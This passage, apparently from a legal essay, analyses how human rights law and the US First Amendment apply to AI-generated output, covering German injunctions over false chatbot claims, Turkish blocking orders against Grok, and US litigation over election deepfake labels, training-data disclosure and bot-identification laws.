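Her anonymity is still weaker than it was. Because the code stays the same, the district can link everything she sends it, and a careless detail in one letter could identify her as the author of them all. The system could solve this without weakening the limit by generating a new code for each consultation, but people would still have to trust it. An employee of a furnace manufacturer who wants to report falsified emissions tests has to believe that the cryptography works and that the issuer has no hidden way to trace her credential. If she doubts either, she may stay silent.

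Other people would have no credential because they lack documents, a suitable phone or legal residence. The World project, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, avoids the need for documents by scanning people's irises, but many will refuse the scan. A credential also doesn't show that its holder wrote what was submitted with it. An operator could pay people to lend theirs, and a resident with a genuine credential can submit a letter she never read.

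The district needs credentials only to report how many people support or oppose the fee. It could count only comments that come with proof that a person sent them, and read the rest for their arguments. The operator's 30,000 letters would then add nothing to the tally, and the employee could still send her evidence without proving anything about herself.

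## International human rights law and machine output

American courts ask first whether the First Amendment covers something and then what category of rule the state has made, and machine-generated speech causes difficulty at both steps. Most other countries have accepted treaties that take a different approach. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, includes the freedom to receive and impart information but does not mention seeking it. Both treaties therefore explicitly protect the right to receive information, which the US Supreme Court had to infer in cases such as *Lamont*.

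Both treaties also list the conditions under which a state may restrict expression, but they are enforced differently. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals, and its judgments bind the state concerned. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, can only issue non-binding findings. It reviews every state that has joined the Covenant, but hears individual complaints only against those that have accepted its complaints procedure. The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that people cannot rely on it directly in American courts.

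### The three-step test applied to a chatbot

Suppose the air district were in a European country, and a chatbot falsely told a resident that a board member had taken €40,000 from a furnace manufacturer. The board member asks a court to order the developer to block every answer that connects her with the furnace industry. The order would interfere with residents' right to receive information, so the state would have to justify it in three steps.

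A restriction on speech must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how it applies. A long-standing civil code provision on false statements should qualify. A decree that lets a ministry remove "harmful AI content" probably would not, because a developer could not tell what it prohibited.

The restriction must also pursue an aim listed in the treaty. Both treaties include national security, public health, morals and the rights or reputations of others, and Article 10 adds several more, such as preventing crime. Protecting the board member's reputation qualifies, but sparing the board embarrassment over its fee does not. States seldom lose at this step, because officials can usually describe their goal as one of the listed aims.

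Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The court considers how pressing the need is, whether a milder measure would work, and whether the harm to expression outweighs the benefit. An order not to repeat the claim about the €40,000 would probably pass, since the claim is false and residents lose nothing of value. The board member's broader request would probably fail, because links between regulators and industry are a matter of public interest and the narrower order would protect her reputation just as well. Falsity alone would not justify a restriction, because international law also protects mistaken opinions and incorrect interpretations of past events (OpenGlobalRights, *Regulation of generative AI must protect freedom of expression*).

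The court can complete all three steps without deciding whether the model, the developer or the user was speaking. It also does not presume that a content-based order is invalid, though the state still has to justify the order.

### Aswad on Article 19

Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that information "of any kind" includes generative AI output, so Article 19 protects people who seek or receive it. People who share the output as part of their own speech also exercise the right to impart information. A resident who posts a chatbot's answer because she agrees with it meets that condition, but it is less clear whether an operator who sends 20,000 letters without reading them does.

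Aswad asks states to justify any restriction on generated output under the usual conditions, and asks companies that offer general-purpose AI to respect freedom of expression in how they run their services. The request to companies rests on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. ECNL (2025), a European non-profit law centre, explains that these principles extend to AI companies a responsibility that historically fell on governments. The principles are not a treaty, so a user cannot sue under them when a chatbot refuses to answer a question.

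Human rights standards would still change how a conscientious company writes its rules. Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* criticises the chatbot Pi for banning "content that may spread misinformation", a rule so vague that it could cover almost any disputed claim. The article calls for public, detailed policies and a solid justification for any restrictions. A company that followed this advice would not refuse a question about a board member's finances merely because the subject was sensitive.

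Human rights law can also work against the developer. Amnesty International argues in a briefing that generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping conflict with it.

### Bassini on Article 10

European lawyers were late to consider whether algorithms produce speech. *Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) attributes this partly to a 2000 EU law that shielded online services from liability for other people's content on the assumption that they were passive intermediaries. A service that claimed to be speaking through its algorithm would have undermined its defence under that law.

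Bassini would protect AI output through the public's right to receive it, and he thinks searching for a speaker is the wrong approach. He argues that copyright needs a human author but protected speech can exist without a speaker. He also thinks treating the output as the programmers' speech would not work well, because an AI system infers its output from data and can depart from what its programmers expected.

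The best precedent for a user challenging the blocking of a chatbot is *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015). A Turkish court had blocked all of YouTube because of ten pages. Three law academics complained, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted them as victims although the order was not directed at them. It found a violation because Turkish law did not authorise blocking an entire site. The academics used YouTube in their work, and the Court has been stricter with casual users. In 2014 it rejected a complaint by one of them, Yaman Akdeniz, about blocked music sites, because he was only one of many users indirectly affected. A researcher who depends on a blocked chatbot would therefore have a better claim than an occasional user.

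Bassini finds less support for a right to *accurate* information. The Strasbourg court mentioned a public right to be "properly informed" in 1979 but dropped the word "properly" in later cases. It has since discussed accuracy mainly in relation to public broadcasting and information from public authorities. A government that wanted to make chatbots truthful could not simply cite an established right of chatbot users.

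Bassini accepts that coverage would still leave legislators broad freedom to regulate. They could prohibit defamatory output or ban chatbots from school examinations. His argument remains a prediction, because the Strasbourg court had not ruled on generative AI when the Council of Europe reviewed the court's case law in December 2025.

### The view that expression rights belong to humans

In July 2025 Grok generated offensive comments about Polish politicians, and Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report the matter to the European Commission. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he told a radio station (Reuters, 2025).

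Bassini summarises a more careful version of this view from the legal scholar Katja de Vries. Article 10 gives its rights to "everyone". The Strasbourg court has read this to include some companies, but de Vries thinks it cannot include AI systems, because only the victim of a violation can bring a complaint. She still agrees with Bassini that the right to receive information is the best basis for protecting generated output.

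Gawkowski's statement is therefore true, but it does not show that a government may suppress whatever a machine produces, because the people who lose access are human. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer quoted in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), is as worried as Gawkowski about chatbots that spread propaganda. But she sees the problem as the difficulty of finding unfiltered information, and official filtering could make that worse.

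The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written by an expert committee and not binding on courts, takes a middle position. It describes the degree of protection for AI-assisted expression as "still debated" and suggests four considerations: how far a person directed the process, what design choices the developer made and why, what the person was trying to express, and how closely the output matches the person's intention. A resident who corrects three drafts of a letter does well on all the considerations that apply to her, while the operator's letters do badly on the first and perhaps the last. These considerations help assess the claim of someone who uses AI to speak, but they are less useful to someone who only wants to read the result.

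### German orders over false statements

German courts have gone furthest in applying existing law to chatbots' errors. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court temporarily barred xAI from repeating Grok's false claim that taxpayers fund Campact, a campaign organisation. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the court accepted the case because Grok had posted in German, for German users, about a German association.

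In May 2026 two publishers won a temporary injunction against Google in the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked the publishers to fraud and subscription traps. Google may not repeat the listed claims, and each violation could cost it up to €250,000.

The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources, and refused to apply the rules that protect search engines from liability for other people's pages. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that the court distinguished summaries, which contain new statements, from lists of links with quotations. The accusations did not appear on the pages that the summaries cited, so the publishers had nobody else to sue.

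The publishers did not have to prove what anyone at Google knew, because the German Civil Code lets a person demand that someone stop making a false statement without showing fault. Damages normally do require fault. An American plaintiff such as Mark Walters usually sues for damages and must prove fault. The German order to stop is less useful to someone who has already lost a job over a false answer.

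The Munich court also gave less weight to expression because a machine had produced it. It reasoned that an algorithm's opinions reflect commercial interests rather than anyone's convictions, according to GizChina's *AI Overview wrong?*. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* adds that the court considered the summaries a feature users could do without. This reasoning does little harm in a case about false accusations, which have no value to readers. It would matter more if a summary accurately reported customers' complaints about a publisher, or offered a harsh but fair assessment. On Bassini's view, readers would have the same interest in such a summary whether or not its source believed anything.

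Other German courts have reached similar results on different legal grounds. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) lists a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability in principle under competition law and a May 2026 Hamm ruling under unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could give the first authoritative answer. The Munich ruling is not final, and Google has announced an appeal, according to ASIS International.

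### Output as personal data or as a systemic risk

European law can also regulate an algorithm's output without asking whether it is speech. In *Google Spain* (2014), a lawyer, Mario Costeja González, objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about a forced sale of his property. The EU's Court of Justice held that Google was processing his personal data and could have to remove the links from searches for his name, even if the newspaper could lawfully keep the notices online. Figueroa contrasts this with *Search King*, in which a court in Oklahoma treated the same kind of computation as Google's opinion.

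Data protection law suits chatbots in one respect, because EU law requires personal data to be accurate whether a person or a machine wrote the sentence. In March 2025 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons, relied on this rule in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. Google can remove a link from its search results, but a developer may be unable to find and change the numbers in a model that produce a false story. A person also cannot demand the deletion of data that others need to exercise their freedom of expression.

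The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation from 2022, treats output as a possible risk to society. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to things such as public debate and fundamental rights. They must also submit to audits and give approved researchers access to data. Gawkowski asked the Commission to use this law to investigate Grok, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. Grok's sexualised images of minors later prompted further investigations by the Commission and by regulators in Britain, Australia and Brazil, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

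The Act fits Grok because X, a very large platform, distributes Grok's posts. It fits a standalone chatbot less easily because, as Bassini points out, the Act's liability rules assume a service that carries other people's content, whereas a chatbot produces its own.

The routes give an injured person different things.

| Route | What she can demand | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Correction or deletion of false data about her, an investigation by the data protection authority, and compensation for damage | Protects people but not companies, so the Munich publishers could not have used it |
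| Digital Services Act | A decision from the platform on her notice of illegal content, with reasons, and a complaint to a regulator | She cannot force a company to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission chooses what to investigate |
| German civil claim | An order not to repeat a specific false statement, with fines for violations | Covers only the statements in the order, and damages usually require fault |

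The Act also gives speakers some protection by requiring platforms to consider users' freedom of expression when they enforce their terms and by letting users contest removals. The duty to reduce systemic risks could have the opposite effect, because a company that fears a fine may suppress lawful output that regulators dislike. Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* argues that the risk provisions in this Act and in the EU's AI Act are broad enough to operate as restrictions on speech. Companies can suppress an answer without an official order, so a reader may have no order to challenge under Article 10.

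### Turkey's orders against Grok

Turkey has ratified both treaties. On 9 July 2025 a criminal court in Ankara ordered a block on about 50 Grok posts that, according to the authorities, insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* traces the posts to a temporary change in Grok's filters. X deleted some of them and hid others from users in Turkey. In September a court ordered a block on Grok's whole account, but nobody had enforced that order by August 2026.

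The less publicized orders are more troubling. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) describes four cases between February 2025 and August 2026, apparently in addition to the 50 posts. The posts concerned allegations that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without the required exam, that another deputy minister was involved in manipulating the stock market, that one university had made an irregular appointment, and that another was connected with fake diplomas. The courts relied on a law that allows blocking to protect national security and public order.

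These orders are based on legislation and cite an aim listed in Article 19. They fail at the final step because a claim about a missed civil service examination does not threaten national security. If the claim was false, the deputy minister could have sought a narrow order like the one in Munich. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warns that the next stage could be attempts to stop AI systems from answering any questions about certain subjects.

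The chatbot cases are a small part of a much larger campaign. The Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026) reports that 21 organisations urged platforms in October 2026 to resist Turkish orders against journalists and activists. Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026) counts nearly 5,000 blocking orders against X accounts between September and November, more than in the previous ten years. India's government also cites public order when it restricts AI output. Its direct blocking orders for online content of all kinds more than doubled to over 24,000 in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press.

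### Proportionality compared with fixed categories

Proportionality handles speech without a speaker better than American doctrine does. In *Garcia*, the argument did not get past whether a chatbot's words were speech at all. Under Article 10, a court could accept that the boy had a real interest in receiving the messages but give it little weight against protecting a child's life. It could treat an adult's question about a furnace fee very differently under the same test.

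International human rights law also allows more direct rules on volume. In *Buckley*, the US Supreme Court rejected limiting some speakers for the sake of others. The Strasbourg court accepted a similar aim in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), when it upheld a ban on political advertising on television and radio meant to stop wealthy groups from dominating debate. A European air district could therefore openly limit each person to one letter so that 300 residents are not drowned out. But it could not set the limit as low as it liked. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), Britain had prosecuted a campaigner who distributed about 25,000 leaflets before an election. The same court found a violation because a £5 cap on her spending left her almost no lawful way to publish them. The district would have to show that milder measures, such as grouping similar letters, would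 not be enough.

The drawback is that nobody can be sure of the result in advance. *Animal Defenders* was decided by nine votes to eight. The Strasbourg court also gives national authorities some latitude in how they balance the competing interests, so a chatbot's answer could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. A developer might respond by applying the strictest country's rule everywhere, and the Munich court encouraged this by refusing to limit its order to Germany, as Oxford Law Blogs notes. American law on chatbots is currently uncertain too, but its rule against viewpoint discrimination is simple. A state that barred chatbots from criticising air regulators would almost certainly lose once a court accepted that the output was speech.

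Turkey shows the greater drawback of proportionality. The test allows officials to restrict speech for a good enough reason, so its protection depends on judges rejecting bad ones. Strasbourg can correct national courts, but slowly. The YouTube ban in *Cengiz* lasted from 2008 to 2010, and the judgment came in 2015. A fixed rule would not have stopped a compliant Turkish judge either, but it would have made it harder to present protecting a deputy minister as protecting public order. European judges could reduce this danger and keep the flexibility of proportionality by refusing to treat criticism of officials as a threat to security or public order merely because a machine produced it.

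## Laws that require AI labels, in American courts

Under the European proportionality test, a label that marks a text as machine-written would usually count as a milder measure than a block. American law gives less weight to that difference, because a legal duty to attach a label is compelled speech, and the First Amendment limits the state's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it.

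Suppose the air district requires every letter drafted with AI to open with the sentence "Artificial intelligence wrote this letter". A resident who gave a chatbot her own objections and rewrote half of its third draft would have to begin with a sentence she considers untrue, written by the officials she is criticising.

The best-known cases on compelled speech concerned beliefs. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it applied the same protection to facts. North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors how much of the money from earlier campaigns had reached the charities. The Court struck down the rule, reasoning that a compelled fact alters a speaker's message just as a compelled opinion does, and that the state could publish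 the figures itself. But it added in a footnote that a state may require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. A duty to disclose that a machine wrote something is similar, because it reveals the source without changing the argument.

### Lighter tests for business speech

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a law dictating what people must say is content-based, so courts start from strict scrutiny. Laws that regulate commercial speech, mainly advertising and other offers to sell something, face a less demanding test.

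The Supreme Court set out the intermediate scrutiny test for advertising in *Central Hudson* (1980). To restrict a truthful advertisement for a lawful product, the state must show that its interest is substantial, that the rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is no more extensive than necessary. New York had banned advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. Its interest in saving energy was substantial, but it lost because the ban also stopped a utility from advertising efficient devices such as heat pumps.

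Courts apply a still easier test to some required disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court thought an advertiser had little legitimate interest in withholding such facts.

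Most disclosure rules pass the *Zauderer* test, so a lot depends on when it applies. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, many courts have applied it to factual disclosures that do not correct misleading advertising, such as country-of-origin labels on meat. Other courts treat it as an exception to *Central Hudson*, and under a minority view it applies only to deceptive advertising.

### How courts narrowed *Zauderer*

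California required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which discourage abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were not licensed medical facilities. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against both requirements. It refused to apply *Zauderer* to the licensed centres' notice because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

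The notice about licences was true and concerned the centres themselves, but California had not shown that it solved a real problem, and it took up too much space. The Court gave the example of a billboard reading "Choose Life", which would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. The Court said it was not questioning ordinary health warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

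The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law made large social media companies report regularly on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The trial judge upheld it under *Zauderer*. The appeals court decided that the reports were not commercial speech, because companies had to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" in them, and it blocked the reporting requirement under strict scrutiny. It suggested that a state could still require a company to publish its existing moderation policies.

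After *NIFLA*, businesses also began to argue that scientific disputes make a warning controversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's notice about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but it later rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagree about the risk. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been more lenient and has applied *Zauderer* to uphold even a disclosure law about abortion. A national company could therefore have to comply with a label requirement in one state but not with the same requirement in another.

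### Election deepfake laws

More than half the states have laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that lobbies for them. Many of these laws allow deepfakes to be published only with a label. These labeling requirements have fared badly in trial courts.

#### California

California's AB 2839, adopted in 2024, covered digitally altered or generated media that a reasonable person would take for a genuine recording. It prohibited fakes of candidates that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and fakes of ballots or voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves and satirists could publish parodies, but only with a disclaimer. Parodies had to be labeled as "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in type at least as large as any other text on the screen.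 Anyone who received a prohibited fake could sue.

Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement. He challenged AB 2839, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, joined him. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for them in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it banned damaging fakes of a candidate but allowed flattering ones. It also treated candidates and broadcasters better than ordinary commentators.

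Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes threaten it, but the state lost because it had not used the least restrictive means. Mendez pointed to alternatives such as existing defamation and privacy laws, public education, and fact-checking by X's Community Notes and by Grok. Grok is a questionable example, since a German court has barred xAI from repeating a false claim that Grok made. A narrower ban might have survived, such as one limited to demonstrably false statements about when and where to vote.

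California argued that the parody label was like campaign finance disclosures. Mendez replied that satire is creative work, that even a transparency rule needs strict scrutiny when it covers noncommercial speech, and that the disclaimer would often fill the whole screen. A mandatory label, he wrote, "would kill the joke". The state offered to give up the size requirement, but he refused because, without the rest of the law, the label rule would apply only to candidates and satirists, not to people who meant to deceive.

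His order, dated 29 August 2025, stops California from enforcing the law against the three plaintiffs but does not mention anyone else.

#### Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191 applied from February to November in election years. It banned deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or changing how people voted, unless it carried a prominent disclaimer that the media had been manipulated and the events had not happened. Offenders faced fines and jail. Legislators had rejected an exemption for parody, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

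The Babylon Bee sued again, with Dawn O'Brien, a resident who shares its posts. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Judge Shanlyn Park ruled on 30 January 2026 that the act discriminated by content and speaker and failed strict scrutiny. She also objected that officials would judge the risk of harm by their own values, which could lead them to target particular viewpoints.

Park faulted Hawaii for not showing that teaching voters about digital media would work less well than the ban. Education seems a poor substitute, since a voter who has learned to distrust videos still can't tell whether a particular one is real. But under strict scrutiny, the burden of proving this was on the state.

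#### Montana

In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on paper flyers. Montana's SB 25 prohibits using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position in campaign advertisements. The committee's lawyers, in HLLI's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*, say the law also compels government-drafted disclaimers and that violations can lead to prosecution. Three candidates complained, and the state's commissioner of political practices opened an investigation.

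The committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. On the eve of the hearing the commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters held that this did not end the case. On 16 September she granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. She limited the order to the plaintiffs because of *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who haven't sued. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order let the committee go ahead with its advertisements for the November election.

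The flyers show why labels appeal to legislators. One reader will see a pride flag in a candidate's photograph as mockery, and another will believe that the candidate posed with it. A small note that the picture was altered would have corrected the second reader without stopping the committee from mocking the candidate. Montana could still pass a law that requires only such a note.

#### Minnesota

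Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake close to an election, without the consent of the person depicted and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. It does not mention labels. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared an unlabelled copy of his Harris video.

In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit left Minnesota's election deepfake law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints much of the opinion. Kohls could not sue because he labels his videos as parody, so no reasonable viewer would take them for real and the law does not cover them. Franson could sue, but she did not get a preliminary injunction because she had waited 16 months. She had also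 voted for the law. A trial judge later also cited delay in refusing to suspend Minnesota's ban on nudification tools.

Under the Eighth Circuit's reading of Minnesota's ban, creators who voluntarily label their work have nothing to fear from the law, which puts pressure on them to add a label. Judge Mendez treated that kind of pressure as compelled speech when California wrote the label into its statute, and a later judge could ask whether Minnesota's ban has the same effect.

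No appeals court has endorsed the reasoning in the California, Hawaii or Montana rulings, and other judges are free to disagree with all three.

### Disclosure laws that have survived so far

California has done better with a law about products. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including its sources, approximate size, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. It also claimed that the state was trying to influence the views Grok expresses by exposing its training data.

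On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, as when a customer wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Nothing in the law's text concerned bias, and xAI's evidence of a hidden motive came from a labour federation that had supported the bill.

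Bernal was inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires. Evidence at trial might show that the summaries are of little use to customers or that the law requires more than necessary.

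xAI's appeal has a strong point that Bernal's reasoning does not fully answer. A state that ordered newspapers to publish a summary of their reporters' sources would face strict scrutiny, even though readers could use the summary to choose a newspaper. Bernal's order depends on treating Grok as a product. If the Ninth Circuit accepted xAI's claim in its Colorado suit that every choice in building Grok is expressive, the training data would look more like a newspaper's sources. On the other side, the law does not tell xAI what data to use, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) notes that the company has already published a summary without apparent harm to its business.

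xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026 to reverse Bernal, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges apply strict scrutiny, laws that make developers publish safety plans, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would also be in danger.

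A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosures gives some idea of how courts might treat laws that require AI labels. On 9 November, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the court considered two California laws at a preliminary stage of the case. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court upheld a requirement that large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. For now, the state may not make the companies report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The court applied strict scrutiny to both requirements, to the first because it concerned other people's conduct and to the second because it called for predictions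 and value judgments on a contested political subject.

Most of the disclosures that AB 2013 requires about training data, such as dates and sizes, resemble a company's report of its own emissions. Whether a dataset contains copyrighted works is a harder case, because the answer may depend on records that other people hold. The safety assessments that SB 53 requires resemble climate-risk reports more closely, since both involve predicting dangers. They may therefore be more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than the training data summaries.

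New York requires a shop that uses a customer's personal data to set her price by algorithm to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the notice implies something sinister. Judge Jed Rakoff applied *Zauderer* and dismissed the suit in October 2025 (opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*, 2025). The notice appears only when it is true, and shops can add that they think such pricing benefits customers. Rakoff reasoned that even if people argue about algorithms in general, no one disputes that a shop displaying the notice used one.

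The federation appealed to the Second Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026) compares the notice to the warning on a packet of cigarettes. The comparison has some force because capital letters do suggest danger, but a shopper who learns that the price was tailored to her can check what others pay, and few would call that irrational fear. The outcome is uncertain. Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reported that in August 2026 the Second Circuit ruled against a New York City law that made delivery apps share customer data with restaurants. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026) points to a newer decision on personalised pricing by the trial court where Rakoff sits.

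### What separates the two groups

| Law | Setting | What the duty or ban depends on | Form of label or disclosure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Elections | Whether a fake could harm a candidate or confidence in a result | On-screen text as large as any other | Unenforceable against the plaintiffs |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Elections | Whether a fake risks harming a candidate or changing votes | Prominent disclaimer | Struck down by a trial judge |
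| Montana SB 25 | Elections | Whether AI misrepresents a candidate | Disclaimer in the state's words | Suspended for the plaintiffs |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Elections | Intent to hurt a candidate or sway a result | None, but a parody label avoids the ban | In force, merits undecided |
| California AB 2013 | Sale of AI models | Facts about training data | Summary on the developer's website | In force, under appeal |
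| New York's pricing notice | Retail | Whether an algorithm used personal data | One sentence beside the price | Upheld by a trial judge, under appeal |

The laws that lost differ from the ones that survived in almost every respect, so these cases alone cannot show which difference mattered most. In other cases, California required businesses to file the social media reports in *X Corp.* and the climate-risk reports in *Sanchez*, but it still lost because the reports called for judgments. In *NIFLA*, the required notice that a centre had no licence stated a plain fact, but the requirement failed largely because of the notice's size. Courts apply an easier test to laws in commercial settings, but a law can still fail that test or be held to a stricter one.

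Nobody has yet tested a modest label for political speech in court. A law could require a small "altered" mark on every realistic fake of a candidate, flattering or insulting. It would not discriminate by viewpoint or require officials to predict harm, and the mark would leave room on the screen for the joke. Under Mendez's reasoning, the law would still face strict scrutiny. But California's comparison with campaign finance would be more persuasive here, because in *Citizens United* eight of the nine justices upheld a requirement that political advertisements name their sponsors. Voters learn from that notice who paid for an advertisement, and they would learn from the mark that its footage is fake. An appeals court could reasonably accept the comparison for ordinary campaign advertisements and reject it for satire.

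Who must attach the label matters as much as its wording. The air district's rule would make the resident label her own political letter, which sells nothing. A law that made the developer label its chatbot as AI would require a company to tell its customers a fact about its product, which is close to what Rakoff upheld. The developer could invoke *Riley*, where the Court refused to apply a lighter test to commercial speech that was "inextricably intertwined" with fully protected speech. A notice at the top of the chat window would be easy to separate from the chatbot's answers, but a label inside every sentence about the furnace fee would not.

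### Bots that must identify themselves

California's bot law, passed in 2018, makes it unlawful to use an online bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message. The law defines a bot as an account on which all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. It applies only when the deception is meant to sell something or influence a vote in an election, and anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

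The part of the law that covers sales resembles the rule in *Zauderer*, because it protects customers from deception. The part that covers elections regulates political speech and would probably face strict scrutiny. It has a better chance of surviving than the deepfake laws, because it requires intent to deceive and does not depend on which candidate benefits. It would not cover the 20,000 letters, because a vote by the air board is not an election. California's 2026 act on automated participation would come closer to covering them, because it applies to agency proceedings.

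New York and California adopted rules for companion chatbots in 2025. California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default repeat the reminder and suggest a break at least every three hours. New York requires notices for users of all ages, at the start of a conversation and every three hours.

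The basic notice is short, true and about the product, so it should pass under *Zauderer* even on a narrow view of that case. Its frequency could be challenged as a burden, as the size of California's parody label was, but one line every three hours is a small burden. A company could also object that the notice spoils the fiction, as Mendez thought the label would spoil a joke. But the characters in *Garcia* allegedly insisted that they were real, so users could be misled in a way that readers of a novel are not.

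SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Because this is an assessment of risk, a company that thinks its service is suitable has an argument based on *Sanchez* and *X Corp.* California would answer that the disclosure is an ordinary safety warning, the kind the Supreme Court did not question in *NIFLA*. That answer is stronger if research supports the warning.

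### How unmasking bots can unmask people

The leading American case on anonymous political speech began in 1988, when Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court reversed the fine, noting that authors may fear retaliation or want readers to judge an argument without knowing who made it.

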